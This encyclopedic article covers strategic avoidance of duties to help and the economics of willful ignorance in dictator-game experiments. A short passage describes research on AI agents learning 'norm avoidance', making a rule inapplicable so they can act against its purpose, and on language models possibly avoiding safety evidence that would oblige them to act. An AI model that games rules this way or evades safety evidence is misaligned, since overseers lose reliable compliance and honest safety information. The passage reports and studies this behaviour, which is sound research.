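# Strategic avoidance of situations that trigger duties to help

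## How a duty to help arises and how it can be avoided

Strategic avoidance of duties to help means staying out of situations in which one would have to help somebody. Economists have studied it in laboratories and outside shops, philosophers have debated what it achieves, and computer scientists have more recently asked whether artificial agents learn it too. A familiar example is a shopper who sees a charity collector at one door of a supermarket and uses the other door, so he is never asked to give and does not have to refuse. In *Avoiding the Ask*, Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman (2017) set up this choice outside a grocery store in suburban Boston.

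A duty to help is a moral, social or legal requirement to benefit someone at some sacrifice to oneself. The shopper's duty, if he has one, is a mild social one, and many people would say he owes the collector nothing. The case is still useful because his options are easy to tell apart. If he had taken the near door, he could have fulfilled the duty by putting a dollar in the kettle or breached it by hearing the request and walking on. If he had walked on because he had given his last cash to the same charity an hour before, he would still have failed to do what the duty required, but with an excuse that most people would accept. By going to the far door, he made sure that the duty never applied to him.

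A duty to help arises when a particular condition, its trigger, is met. Duty avoidance means arranging one's situation so that the trigger never occurs. Excuse-seeking is the related practice of choosing a situation because it provides a justification for not helping. For example, a shopper who leaves his wallet in the car so that he can truthfully tell a charity collector he has no cash is seeking an excuse, but he has not avoided the request that triggers the duty.

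The same act can both prevent a request and provide a reason to refuse it. The philosopher Danny Weltman (2024), in *The Paper Chase Case and Epistemic Accounts of Request Normativity*, imagines two neighbors who look after each other's cats. One learns that the other has a conference out of town and will want a cat-sitter. He books a trip for the same days, though he could go at any time, and casually mentions it. The other neighbor never asks, and if asked, he could say that he will be away.

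### Knowing, being asked, being there

Legal duties to help are a clear example because a legislature has to write down what triggers them. Under the *Good Samaritan Law* in the Minnesota Statutes (2025), a person at the scene of an emergency who knows that someone else faces or has suffered grave physical harm must give reasonable assistance if they can do so without danger to themselves or others. Calling the police or an ambulance may be enough. Anyone who fails to assist commits a petty misdemeanor. This is a conditional obligation, meaning that a person must act only if certain conditions are met. Here, the person must be at the scene, know about the harm, and be able to help safely. A motorist who sees smoke ahead and turns off before the crash never reaches the scene. Another who drives past looking only at the road may not know that anyone is hurt. Under the wording of the statute,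 neither has broken the law, unless a court treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

Knowledge of a need is the trigger people can most easily avoid in private. They can leave an appeal letter unopened, or buy a shirt without looking up who sewed it. Economists call this willful ignorance, which means choosing not to learn easily available facts about how one's choice affects others. The usual laboratory version is a game in which the recipient's payoff stays hidden unless the decision-maker clicks to reveal it. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, describe willful ignorance as an excuse for dodging moral obligations, so it is a form of excuse-seeking as much as of duty avoidance. The ignorance is rarely complete, since someone who deliberately leaves a letter unopened has some idea of what is in it. One could argue that this suspicion alone gives them a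 duty to open it.

A request is a different kind of trigger, because another person controls it. In *Giving Practical Reasons*, the philosopher David Enoch (2011) gives the example of a mediocre paper he is writing on a topic that does not interest you. You have no reason to read it until he asks you to take a look. On this account, as Weltman (2022) describes it in *What Makes Requests Normative?*, the conditional "if X asks Y to do Z, Y has a reason to do Z" already holds before the request, and X makes the "if" part true by asking. Such conditionals hold only for some acts, so a request to commit murder, for example, gives nobody a reason to do it.

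In *How Requests Create Reasons*, Mossé observes that most duties of mutual aid are imperfect, meaning that they leave each of us to decide when to help and whom. A commuter who notices a stranger puzzling over a subway map can legitimately walk by, thinking that he will help the next one. But he can think this every time and end up helping nobody. Once the stranger asks him for directions, intending to help someone else is no longer enough. He must help or have a reason for not helping on this occasion.

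Mossé's account also makes sense of what the shopper gains by using the far door. He keeps his discretion, and he can still think of himself as someone who gives to charity, at another time and to another collector, because nothing has tested that belief.

Weltman argues, against both Enoch and Mossé, that a request only reveals a reason that already existed, chiefly the fact that somebody wants or needs something. One case seems to count against this view. An academic sees a colleague coming to ask for comments on a draft and slips out by the back exit. If he already knows what the colleague wants, and a request adds only information, he seems to have no reason to leave. Weltman answers that the academic leaves to keep plausible deniability, so that he can later act as though he had never known. If a third colleague in the office said aloud what the visitor was coming for, the academic would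 lose that deniability and, Weltman thinks, the point of leaving. This test is not clean, because leaving would still spare the academic the awkwardness of refusing in person. Weltman grants that real people have such further reasons to leave, and stipulates that the academic has none.

If a request triggers the duty, the academic who leaves by the back exit has avoided it. But on the view that knowing help is needed is enough, he already had the duty when he picked up his coat, and he breaches it by leaving discreetly.

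The remaining trigger is being present and able to help, which people avoid by changing their route or schedule. *What you don't know won't hurt me* (Dana, Cain and Dawes, 2006) gives the simple example of crossing the street to avoid a beggar. A ship's master does the same on a larger scale by setting a course well clear of waters where people in small boats get into trouble. The neighbor who schedules a trip for when his help will be needed still knows about the need but makes himself unable to help.

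### Why economists cared

Much of the evidence comes from the dictator game. In its standard form, the experimenter gives one player, the "dictator", a sum of money, often $10, to split with an anonymous stranger however she likes. The recipient usually knows the rules, must accept the split, and cannot retaliate. The two play once and never swap roles.

Each of these features removes a selfish reason for being generous. Andreoni and colleagues recount that, before such experiments, economists tended to see apparent altruism as indirect selfishness, with people helping because they expected something back, feared sanctions, or were related to the beneficiary. None of these reasons applies in a single anonymous round between strangers, so a dictator who cared only about her own money would keep all of it. Many dictators still give some away, and economists naturally concluded that these dictators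 care how the recipient fares.

They built that conclusion into formal models in which a person's satisfaction, or utility, depends on what everyone receives. Dana and colleagues call these distributional models. A well-known example, which Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999, assumes that people dislike unequal outcomes. For a dictator who ends up with at least as much as the recipient, it reads

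utility = own payoff − β × (own payoff − recipient's payoff),

where β measures how much she minds being ahead. Each dollar she gives away costs her one dollar and narrows the gap by two. Giving is therefore worth it when β is above one half, and she then goes on giving until the shares are equal. Below one half she keeps everything. The simple version does not produce the gifts in between, though versions with curved utility can. Either way, the gift shows a concern for the outcome.

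Suppose the dictator can now pay $1 to leave the game, keeping $9 while the recipient gets nothing. Her utility from leaving is 9 − 9β. If she stays and gives $1, she also keeps $9, but her utility is 9 − 8β, which is higher whenever she minds inequality at all. If she does not mind it (β = 0), staying and keeping the full $10 is better than leaving. Leaving is therefore not her best choice for any value of β.

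The argument does not depend on this particular formula. Dana and colleagues point out that a selfish dictator does better by keeping $10 than by paying to leave, and one who cares about the recipient does better by keeping $9 and giving $1. Someone who only wanted others to be better off would not pay to avoid the chance to help them. If people do pay, or walk to another door, or wait for a collector to go home, at least some of their giving must come from something other than a preference about who ends up with what.

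In a telephone experiment that Gaertner published in 1973, a Black caller rang white liberals and conservatives, apparently by mistake, explained that he had used his last dime, and asked them to call a tow truck for him. Gaertner could record separately who helped after hearing the request and who hung up before it came. A person who would make the call if asked, but hangs up early, has in effect chosen not to find out whether anyone needs help, which is odd if their concern is for the stranded driver.

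Researchers have offered three explanations for the other motive, and they make different predictions. Dana and colleagues propose that many dictators give what they think the recipient expects of them. This concern should lapse when the recipient cannot learn of the choice, because someone who never hears of the game can expect nothing. Other researchers stress social pressure, the discomfort of refusing someone in person. That discomfort ends with the encounter and should not matter when nobody is there to refuse. Others point to self-image, the wish to go on believing that one is a good person, which could influence giving even in complete secrecy.

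None of these explanations implies that the avoider is callous. Andreoni and colleagues observe that a purely selfish shopper gains nothing from using the far door, since he can walk past the collector untroubled. They suggest that avoiders know a request will stir their sympathy and lead them either to give or to feel guilty, so they keep away from it, as a dieter keeps away from chocolate cake. If so, avoidance partly reflects concern for others. It still undermines the older reading of the dictator game, because such a person's generosity depends on what she has let herself be exposed to.

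### Innocent reasons for staying away

People can avoid a request for help for innocent reasons. A shopper may use the far door because he parked beside it. A householder may ignore the bell because answering takes time, because she doubts that the stranger is safe, or because she wants an undisturbed evening. Andreoni and colleagues give time and safety as examples of motives for avoiding a fundraiser that have nothing to do with giving. Ignorance can be innocent too. Grossman and Hua note that inattention and limited working memory may account for a sizable portion of the choices that look like willful ignorance in experiments. The neighbor who booked his trip before he heard about the conference leaves the cats no better off, but, as Weltman says, he has done nothing wrong.

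An innocent act and a strategic one can look identical to an observer. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, the computer scientist Benoît Alcaraz (2026) gives the example of people who adopted dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns, reportedly in part to get around the restrictions on going outside. People who already owned a dog, or wanted one anyway, walked it under the same exception without trying to evade the rules.

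The useful test is whether the person would have made the same choice if there had been no duty to escape. The man who parked by the far door would have used it with or without a collector at the near one. An experimenter can approximate the test by changing the trigger, keeping the time, privacy and danger involved as constant as possible, and seeing whether behavior changes. This works better for groups than for individuals. A shopper can be in a hurry and also dread the collector, and comparing crowds can show that the request drove some people away, but not which ones. Outside experiments, the evidence is usually weaker still and limited to timing, stated reasons or written orders.

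### People and learned agents

Avoidance raises questions about people's motives, in particular how much ordinary helping depends on the helper having failed to avoid the situation that called for it. Trachtman (2011), in a plain-language account of *Avoiding the Ask*, pointed out that people partly create the circumstances in which they give, so a researcher who looks only at the giving misses how those circumstances came about.

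The other question is whether artificial agents acquire similar behavior when they learn from rewards or large amounts of data. This would not require embarrassment or guilt. If a rule applies only under some condition, and obeying it reduces the agent's reward, training may favor behavior that keeps that condition from being met. Alcaraz calls it norm avoidance when an agent makes a rule inapplicable so that it can act against the rule's purpose without violating the rule. Many of these rules are prohibitions with exceptions rather than duties to help, but the maneuver has the same form as the shopper's.

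The nearest counterpart to this avoidance in language models is willful ignorance. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) takes its hypothesis directly from research on people: a model may be less inclined to look for evidence of a safety problem when finding any would oblige the model to fix the problem.

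## The dictator game in which the recipient's payoff is hidden

Most laboratory research on willful ignorance goes back to an experiment that Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang published in 2007. They doubted that people who share money in a dictator game do so because they want the recipient to have it. To test this, they gave dictators a free and easy way to avoid learning what the recipient would get. A dictator who shares because she cares about the outcome should want to know it.

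Dictators in this experiment chose between two options instead of dividing a sum as they liked. In the baseline condition, option A paid the dictator $6 and the recipient $1, while option B paid them $5 each. Of 19 dictators, 14 (74%) chose B, giving up $1 to give an anonymous stranger $4 more.

In the hidden-information condition, the dictator's payoffs were the same as in the baseline, but the recipient's depended on which of two states applied. In the conflict state, the recipient's payoffs also matched the baseline. In the aligned state, they were swapped, so option A was better for both players.

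| Option | Dictator gets | Recipient gets in the conflict state | Recipient gets in the aligned state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

The dictator knew that the two states were equally likely. Her screen showed her own payoffs but not the recipient's, and she could click a button, at no charge, to see which state applied. She then chose A or B, whether or not she had clicked. If she clicked and found the conflict state, she knew that choosing B would cost her $1 and give the recipient $4 more, a trade that most people in the baseline had made. If she found the aligned state, she could take her $6 with a clear conscience. If she did not click, she never learned whether helping the recipient would have cost her anything.

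Spiekermann (2013) reports in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* that 44% of the dictators in this condition (14 of 32) chose without clicking, and 86% of those took A. A fair comparison with the baseline includes only the 16 dictators who were in the conflict state, whether they knew it or not. Of these, 10 (63%) chose A, up from 26% in the baseline.

If those 16 had behaved like the baseline dictators, about 12 would have chosen B, but only six did. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) breaks down the choices by whether the dictator had clicked to see the recipient's payoffs. All eight who had not clicked chose A. Of the eight who had clicked, six chose B, which is about the baseline rate. The shortfall in B choices therefore came entirely from dictators who had not looked, and most of them would probably have chosen B if the screen had shown them the recipient's payoffs.

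Dana, Weber and Kuang used "moral wiggle room" to mean features of a situation that let a person act selfishly without clearly acting unfairly. They also tested two other ways of providing it. In the first, two dictators chose at the same time and the selfish outcome occurred only if both chose it, so neither was solely to blame. Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006), a post on an economics blog, compares this to two people who each indulge in something sinful only if the other does too. In the second, a timer could decide the outcome if the dictator was slow, so a recipient who got $1 could not be sure that anyone had chosen that amount. Dictators were less generous in both versions than in the baseline.

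### Why a fair-minded dictator should click

A little arithmetic shows why the 44% was a surprise. Suppose that each dollar the recipient gets is worth w dollars to the dictator. A purely selfish dictator has w = 0, and one who cares about the stranger as much as about herself has w = 1. In the conflict state, A is worth 6 + w to her and B is worth 5 + 5w. She prefers B when

5 + 5w > 6 + w, that is, when w > 1/4.

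The threshold is the one dollar she gives up divided by the four dollars the recipient gains. In the aligned state, A is better for anyone who does not wish the recipient harm.

If a dictator does not click, she expects the recipient to get $3 on average from either option, so A is worth 6 + 3w to the dictator and B is worth 5 + 3w. A is better by a dollar whatever the value of w. Without the information, she cannot help the recipient on purpose, so she might as well keep the extra dollar.

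If she clicks, and her w is above 1/4, she will choose B in the conflict state and A in the aligned state. The recipient then gets $5 either way, and she gets $5 or $6 with equal probability, so clicking is worth 5.5 + 5w. Her gain over staying ignorant is

(5.5 + 5w) − (6 + 3w) = 2w − 1/2,

which is positive exactly when w is above 1/4. If her w is below 1/4 she will choose A in both states, so clicking makes no difference to her.

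The threshold for clicking is thus the same as the threshold for choosing B, so everyone who would be fair when informed should click. Only people who would choose A anyway have no reason to. Since 26% chose A in the baseline, at most about 26% should have stayed ignorant, and fewer if some selfish people clicked out of curiosity.

Other models of preferences over outcomes lead to the same result. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, a dictator prefers B in the conflict state when β, her dislike of being ahead, is above 1/5. She clicks to reveal the recipient's payoff under the same condition, because free information is worth having whenever it might improve her choice. Spiekermann therefore concludes that the experiment rules out theories that explain dictators' behavior by preferences over distributions alone.

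The 44% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the groups are so small that the gap between 14 out of 32 and 5 out of 19 could easily be due to chance. The fall in fair choices from 74% to 37% is harder to dismiss, but it also comes from only 35 people, so much depends on whether other researchers get the same result.

### Replications

Larson and Capra suspected that having to click to reveal the recipient's payoff slightly discouraged dictators from looking. Clicking takes a little effort and delays the dictator's payment. People also tend to judge harmful acts more harshly than equally harmful omissions, so leaving the button alone may feel more innocent than actively refusing to look.

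They therefore replaced the computer with folders and envelopes. Each dictator had to open one of two folders, only one of which showed the recipient's payoffs, so that both choices required an act and took the same time and effort. The procedure was also double-blind. Dictators took their own cash from an envelope and dropped the recipient's share into a box, and the experimenters never knew who had chosen what.

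Of the dictators who could stay ignorant, 53% did, and all of them took A. In the conflict state, fair choices fell from 78% in the baseline to 22% when the recipient's payoff was hidden. This drop is even larger than in the original, but the experiment had only 54 students, half of them recipients. The percentages are consistent with a comparison of two groups of nine dictators, and the reported p-value of 0.028 is consistent with a one-sided test. A two-sided test on the same numbers would give about 0.057.

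One difference from the original experiment was that 60% of the dictators who looked and found the conflict state took A anyway, compared with 25% in the original. The 60% is three people out of about five, so the difference may be due to chance. Larson and Capra speculate that these dictators felt less guilty because recipients could not be sure that the dictators had looked.

The ignorance rate in the original experiment is typical for this game. Grossman and Hua collected the rates from 14 published articles that used it. They ranged from 16% to 73%, with a median of 44%, and in 11 of the 14 articles more than a third of participants stayed ignorant. Across all the studies, 1,492 of 3,332 people (45%) did not look at the recipient's payoff.

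Researchers can explain some of the spread. Grossman and Hua report that people look more often when looking costs little or when being fair costs them less, and less often under time pressure. A lower cost of fairness should make people look more often, because a smaller sacrifice lowers the threshold and gives more people a reason to look. A larger benefit to the recipient should also lower the threshold, but *Save the planet or close your eyes?* (Lind, Nyborg and Pauls, 2018) cites Joël van der Weele's finding that raising the recipient's stakes made little difference to how many people looked.

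Lauren Feiler found that more people stay ignorant when conflict is less likely, which the simple model does not predict. If conflict has probability p, and p is no more than one half, a dictator with w above 1/4 gains p(4w − 1) from clicking. Her gain shrinks as p falls but stays positive, so she should still click if clicking is no trouble at all. Feiler's result makes sense if clicking is a slight nuisance, or if people find it easier to live with a small chance of having hurt someone.

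How the choice is laid out can matter more than any of these. As Lind and colleagues report, Zachary Grossman found that 45% of dictators stayed ignorant when ignorance was the default, 25% when they had to choose actively whether to look, and only 3% when the recipient's payoffs appeared unless they opted out. Yet Larson and Capra had also required an active choice, and more than half of their dictators declined to look. Any single percentage therefore reflects the particular screen or set of folders used, as well as the participants.

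### How much generosity ignorance removes

The share of participants who avoid learning the recipient's payoff does not measure how much recipients lose, because some of those participants would have been selfish anyway. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023), the first meta-analysis of the subject, addresses this problem. It covers 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants and 56 treatment effects. On average, 40% of participants avoided the information, and altruistic behavior was 15.6 percentage points lower than when everyone received it.

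These two numbers allow a rough estimate of how many avoiders would otherwise have been generous. Suppose that people who look behave as they would if informed automatically, and that people who do not look choose selfishly. Then the whole fall of 15.6 points comes from avoiders who would otherwise have been generous, and they make up 15.6/40, or about 39%, of all avoiders. The other 61% would have chosen selfishly anyway. The corresponding share in the original experiment was about three quarters, so the average study finds a real but much smaller effect.

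Vu and colleagues also compared people who chose to learn the consequences with people who learned them automatically. The first group was 7 percentage points more likely to be generous, according to the website Neuroscience News. According to Big Think, a popular science site, the researchers reasoned that the two groups should be about equally generous if people stay ignorant merely because they are not paying attention. The difference they found is what they would expect if less generous people tend to avoid the information.

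The gap is modest, however. If the 60% who look at the recipient's payoff are 7 points above average, the 40% who do not must be about 10.5 points below it. The two groups overlap, and many of the avoiders would have been generous if informed.

The gap also cannot establish why people avoid the information. Inattentive participants might care less about the recipient, which would produce a gap even if nobody wanted an excuse. Or looking might itself make people more generous, since someone who has asked what a stranger stands to lose may find it awkward to ignore the answer.

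Another argument Vu and colleagues give for selfishness as the main motive is that people who stay ignorant choose the selfish option more often. In *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026) call this inference premature. As the arithmetic above shows, A is the better choice for any dictator who has not looked, whatever her reason, so even an altruist who didn't look because she was absent-minded would choose it.

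Most earlier studies used participants from a few Western countries. Catherine Molho and three colleagues ran the experiment with 7,978 people in 20 countries, including Nigeria, Egypt, Indonesia, Brazil and Japan, with roughly 400 in each. Participants chose between a selfish and a prosocial division of real money in one of three settings. In the first, they knew the consequences and chose privately. In the second, they knew the consequences and their choice would appear online for all participants to see. In the third, they could avoid learning the consequences.

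*Guilt makes us more prosocial* (2025), a University of Amsterdam press release about the study, reports that 60% of participants made the prosocial choice when they knew the consequences, compared with 41% when they could avoid knowing. *Wilfully ignoring inconvenient information decreases prosociality across diverse cultures* (Molho, 2025) reports that the drop appeared in every country, though its size varied. Making the choices public had almost no effect.

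The fall of 19 points is slightly larger than the average in the meta-analysis, and the sample is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. The study is less informative about reputation because, as Molho acknowledges, the audience consisted of anonymous strangers, and people might care much more about being seen by someone they will meet again.

### Studies that found little or no effect

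Lind and colleagues ran their version at the University of Oslo in 2015. The recipient was a charity that funds climate projects in poor countries. The selfish option paid the student 120 kroner and the charity 20, while the generous one paid 100 to each. Choosing the generous option cost the student 20 kroner and gave the charity 80 more, so the threshold for w was again 1/4. In the hidden version, the student could click a button marked "Show correct table" to see the charity's payoffs.

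Only 22% of the students (13 of 59) stayed ignorant of the charity's payoff. In the baseline 18% made the selfish choice, and in the hidden version 22% of those in the conflict state did, a difference that chance could easily produce. People who care only about outcomes would behave almost exactly this way. About a fifth of the students did not care enough about the charity to give up the money, and about as many did not bother to look.

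The students who stayed ignorant were also much more likely to be selfish. In the conflict state, 7 of 12 took the larger payment, compared with 5 of the 43 who had looked. Lind and colleagues point out that these students may have had no interest in the charity, and therefore none in its payoffs, so the difference is not clear evidence of excuse-seeking.

The Oslo experiment had about a 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Dana, Weber and Kuang found, but it was too small to rule out an average effect. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference in selfish choices runs from a 12-point fall to a 20-point rise, which includes the meta-analysis's average of 15.6 points. The Oslo result therefore contradicts the original experiment much more clearly than it contradicts the literature as a whole.

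Lind and colleagues suggest several reasons for the low rate of ignorance. A climate charity may seem more deserving than another student in the same room, and an obligation to the environment may be harder to set aside than a convention of sharing with a stranger. Norwegians may disapprove more of choosing not to know. The screen may also have made looking feel like an active choice, which lowered ignorance in Grossman's experiment.

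In another version, a second participant could force the dictator to see the information. Nearly all dictators (94%) then chose to see it without being forced, but this did not make them more generous.

The charitable recipient is probably not the whole explanation. Lind and colleagues note that Christine Exley had earlier used a charity and found substantially more selfish choices when participants could stay ignorant. The recent experiment by tho Pesch and colleagues also used a charity, and 22.5% of participants stayed ignorant, nearly the same rate as in Oslo. Selfish choices still rose by 12 points when ignorance was available.

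Because each participant played both versions, tho Pesch and colleagues could see who changed. About 17% were generous when the payoffs were visible and selfish when they could stay ignorant, and roughly three quarters of these had not looked. Only about 3% switched the other way. The design also reveals a weakness in using the share of people who are selfish in the baseline as a ceiling on the share who stay ignorant. If some selfish people reveal the payoffs out of curiosity, the share who stay ignorant can remain under the ceiling even though some generous people are avoiding the information.

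*An experimental study of information transparency and social preferences on donation behaviors* (She and Sanfey, 2023) likewise found that hiding a charity's payoff had no effect on donations. The 114 participants, recruited online, chose repeatedly between an even split of ten coins and an uneven one. They were more inclined to look up the payoffs of the charitable cause they ranked highest, but this did not change how much they gave.

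Their design was quite different from the original, however. The uneven split favored the charity in half of the trials with full information, so there was often no selfish gain to hide. The stakes were also small, since each coin was worth €0.15 and only one of 40 trials counted for payment. In the hidden version, the total had a 50% chance of being ten coins, and a participant who saw her own share could then work out the charity's. The null result is therefore weak evidence about what people do when they can learn an unwelcome fact with a single click.

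Reciprocity is a different case because the second person owes something in return for what the first person did. In a trust game, one player can hand money to another, the experimenter increases the amount, and the second player decides how much to give back. In a moonlighting game, the first player can also take money, and the second can respond by rewarding or punishing. In *Resisting Moral Wiggle Room*, van der Weele, Kulisa and colleagues (2014) gave the second player in both games the kind of excuse that had strongly reduced giving in dictator games. It had no effect on how often people reciprocated. They concluded that concern for one's image is not a main reason for returning favors, and that the results of dictator games may not carry over to other settings.

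Regner (2017), in *Reciprocity under moral wiggle room*, reached a different conclusion using a trust game modeled closely on Dana, Weber and Kuang's experiment. The first player could take a safe payoff or enter the game and let the second player decide the division. Second players made fewer selfish choices than ordinary dictators did, apparently because the first player had trusted them. But they became significantly more selfish when Regner gave them moral wiggle room, and he infers that people return favors partly because they feel obliged to.

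The disagreement may arise because an excuse is less useful in a trust game. The second player already knows that someone has taken a risk on her, and avoiding information afterwards can't change that. She can still use uncertainty to make a selfish choice easier to defend, as Regner's participants seem to have done, but she is then excusing a breach of a duty she already has.

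## Experiments that test whether ignorance serves as an excuse

A dictator who takes the larger payoff without clicking may want an excuse, or she may just not have bothered to click. Her behavior looks the same either way. To tell the motives apart, researchers have changed the hidden-payoff game in ways that should affect dictators who want an excuse but not careless ones, or vice versa.

They also had to explain how ignorance could work as an excuse. The dictator knows that she could have looked for free and chose not to, so it is hard to see why her ignorance should help her keep thinking of herself as a decent person.

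### How chosen ignorance can protect self-image

Grossman and van der Weele presented a mathematical model in *Self-Image and Strategic Ignorance in Moral Dilemmas* (2013) and later published it in *Self-image and willful ignorance in social decisions* (2017). They assume that a person cannot directly observe how much she cares about others, or later forgets why she acted as she did. She therefore judges her character from her behavior, much as a stranger would. Bénabou and Henkel's *Identity as Self-Image* (2025) reviews the wider economic literature on people who make choices partly to protect such beliefs about themselves.

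The agent in the model first decides whether to find out if a costly act would help someone, and then whether to perform it. Her utility is

u = a(θW − c) − kI + μE[θ | what she learned and did].

Here a is 1 if she performs the act and 0 if she does not, and c is the act's cost to her. W, the benefit to the other person, is w with probability p and zero otherwise. Her altruism, θ, is the weight she puts on that benefit. The variable I is 1 if she looks and 0 if she does not, and k is the cost of looking. The last term is her image, meaning the altruism an observer would infer from her behavior, multiplied by μ, the importance she attaches to that image. The observer could be another person, but Grossman and van der Weele mainly have in mind the agent herself, looking back on her behavior.

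A fraction ε of agents are purely selfish and care about neither the other person nor their own image (θ = μ = 0). The rest are "social" agents, whose altruism lies between 0 and 1. They care about their image, but not enough to perform the costly act for that reason alone.

Grossman and van der Weele prove that, if help is likely enough to be needed and looking is neither too costly nor too hard to avoid, there is an equilibrium in which social agents split at some level of altruism. Those above it look, and help when help is needed, while the rest don't look and keep their money. In an equilibrium, no agent would gain by behaving differently, and observers draw the right conclusions on average.

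An example with invented numbers makes the logic easier to follow. Suppose that helping costs 1, is worth 2 to the other person, and is needed with probability 80%. Looking is free and μ is one half. One agent in five is purely selfish and looks out of curiosity, and the altruism of the others is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The dividing line then falls at about 0.36, and an observer draws these conclusions:

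| What the agent did | Who behaves this way | Inferred altruism |
|---|---|---|
| Looked, saw that help was needed, and helped | Social agents above 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Looked, saw that help was not needed, and kept the money | Social agents above 0.36 and purely selfish agents | 0.49 |
| Did not look and kept the money | Social agents below 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Looked, saw that help was needed, and kept the money | Purely selfish agents only | 0 |

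Staying ignorant makes a poor impression, but a better one than knowingly refusing to help. An agent whose altruism is 0.34 would help if she learned that help was needed, because helping is worth 0.68 − 1 + 0.34 = 0.02 to her and refusing is worth 0. Finding out whether help is needed is worth about 0.06 to her, counting the chance that it is not. Staying ignorant is worth half of 0.18, or 0.09, so she does not find out, and she can afterwards truthfully tell herself that she would have helped if she had known.

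The same reasoning can explain why more people sometimes stay ignorant when payoffs are hidden than choose selfishly when all the payoffs are visible. When payoffs are visible, anyone who keeps the money appears purely selfish, which pushes some moderately altruistic people into giving. When they are hidden, many purely selfish people check them out of curiosity. Checking is then weaker evidence of good character, so some moderately altruistic people no longer find it worth the money they might give up.

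The model also has an equilibrium in which observers think so badly of ignorance that no social agent chooses it. It therefore shows that chosen ignorance can work as an excuse, but experiments are needed to find out whether it does. For most parameter values, the model implies that fewer agents stay ignorant as conflict becomes less likely, because looking then offers a good chance of improving one's image without giving anything up. This implication looks wrong, because Lauren Feiler found the opposite.

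### Looking afterwards and paying not to look

Grossman and van der Weele's first test, at the University of California, Santa Barbara, changed what dictators could gain from ignorance. One group played the standard hidden version. Another had to enter a choice for each state in advance, and the computer applied the one that matched the actual state. These dictators could also click to see the state, but the information could no longer affect what they did.

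People who care only about outcomes should be less interested in information they cannot use. Under the self-image model, they should be more interested in it, provided that most people are curious. A dictator who has written down what she would do in the conflict state has already revealed her character to herself, so ignorance no longer protects her self-image and she may as well look.

In the standard version, 54% of dictators stayed ignorant, compared with 26% in the other version. Some dictators in the other version had chosen to be fair only in the conflict state, so they would have learned the state from their own payment anyway. About three quarters of them still clicked to reveal it.

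This is strong evidence against theories based only on outcomes, which predict a change in the other direction. It is weaker evidence against carelessness as an explanation, because a dictator who has to fill in a choice for each state must study the recipient's payoffs, and that alone could make her curious about which ones apply.

In the second test, in Frankfurt, dictators had to click either to reveal the recipient's payoff or to leave it hidden. Both choices were free in one condition, looking cost €0.50 in another, and not looking cost €0.50 in a third. In the third condition, 12% (4 of 33; 95% confidence interval 4% to 28%) paid not to look, which nobody who cares only about outcomes would do. Daylian Cain and Jason Dana independently found a similar minority.

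Charging dictators to stay ignorant more than halved the number who did, so most people who stay ignorant when it is free would not pay even half a euro to do so. Charging for information more than doubled the number who stayed ignorant, but this is weak evidence about whether ignorance serves as an excuse. Being fair in this version cost the dictator €4 and gave the recipient only €5 more, so even a dictator who cared about the recipient as much as about herself would gain just €0.50, on average, from looking.

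Grossman and van der Weele also asked participants about their reasons. Of the 11 who stayed ignorant when both options were free, three wanted to avoid a "bad conscience" and two wanted to avoid "having to be nice". Participants may also have cared what the experimenter thought, since three dictators who had looked and then chosen the selfish option falsely reported that they had been ignorant.

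### Ignorance without a motive

The main rival explanation is that many people stay ignorant because they are inattentive, hurried, confused or content with the default. *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns* (Exley and Kessler, 2023) measures this with a version of the game in which ignorance could not serve as an excuse. The payoffs, the screen and the hidden information stayed the same, but the dictator's share went to another participant. The dictator was now choosing payoffs for two strangers and gained nothing from either option. If she wanted to appear fair, she could reveal the hidden information and choose accordingly without losing any money.

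Exley and Kessler ran six studies with 6,421 people, most of them online workers. When the dictator's own money was at stake, between 62% and 73% did not look, compared with between 41% and 56% when it was not. Exley and Kessler attribute the difference to image concerns. It makes up between 14% and 34% of the avoidance, depending on the study, and the rest has some other cause.

Earlier researchers had often compared the share of people who stay ignorant with the share who are selfish when they know the payoffs, and interpreted the gap as a sign of excuse-seeking. By that method, between 40% and 56% of the avoidance in these studies would have counted as image-driven. Exley and Kessler point out that the gap can understate excuse-seeking, because selfish people who are classed as indifferent may still want the excuse. It can also overstate excuse-seeking, because some generous people may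 fail to look only because they are distracted.

Exley and Kessler ran another version in which the dictator received both payoffs herself, to test whether people pay less attention when none of the money is theirs. She had no one to feel guilty about, and looking would have raised her average earnings from $0.90 to $1.05. Still, 55% of dictators did not look, almost exactly the rate when both payoffs went to strangers. The pattern remained when the stakes were ten times as large.

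Some of the remaining avoidance has a motive other than protecting one's image. When Exley and Kessler changed the payoffs so that the two strangers' interests never conflicted, avoidance fell from 54% to 44%. Some people apparently dislike choosing between two other people, or dislike learning that the better set of payoffs is unavailable. But 44% still ignored free, useful information for no evident reason.

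The default explains much of this ignorance. In Zachary Grossman's *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences* (2014), almost no dictators stayed ignorant when they had to click to do so. Carelessness would produce this pattern, since careless people accept the default. Excuse-seeking would produce it too, because not getting round to looking is a better excuse than asking not to be told.

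Exley and Kessler's figures help separate the effect of inattention from that of excuse-seeking. When the dictator had nothing to gain from being selfish, requiring an active choice cut avoidance from 47% to 25%. In the ordinary version, where the dictator could gain, it cut avoidance from 65% to 21%. The drop was about twice as large when an excuse was useful, which suggests that the active choice both made people more attentive and kept ignorance from serving as an excuse. Once people had to choose actively, the temptation to be selfish no longer raised avoidance. The comparison is rough because the two versions come from different studies.

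Small changes in layout can have similar effects, though not reliably. In *Unwillingly informed*, Grossman, Hua and colleagues (2026) more than halved the rate of ignorance by having dictators decide on one screen whether to look, then choose the payoffs on the next. But Grossman and Hua note that in versions of Grossman's earlier experiment, the rate was nearly the same with one screen as with two.

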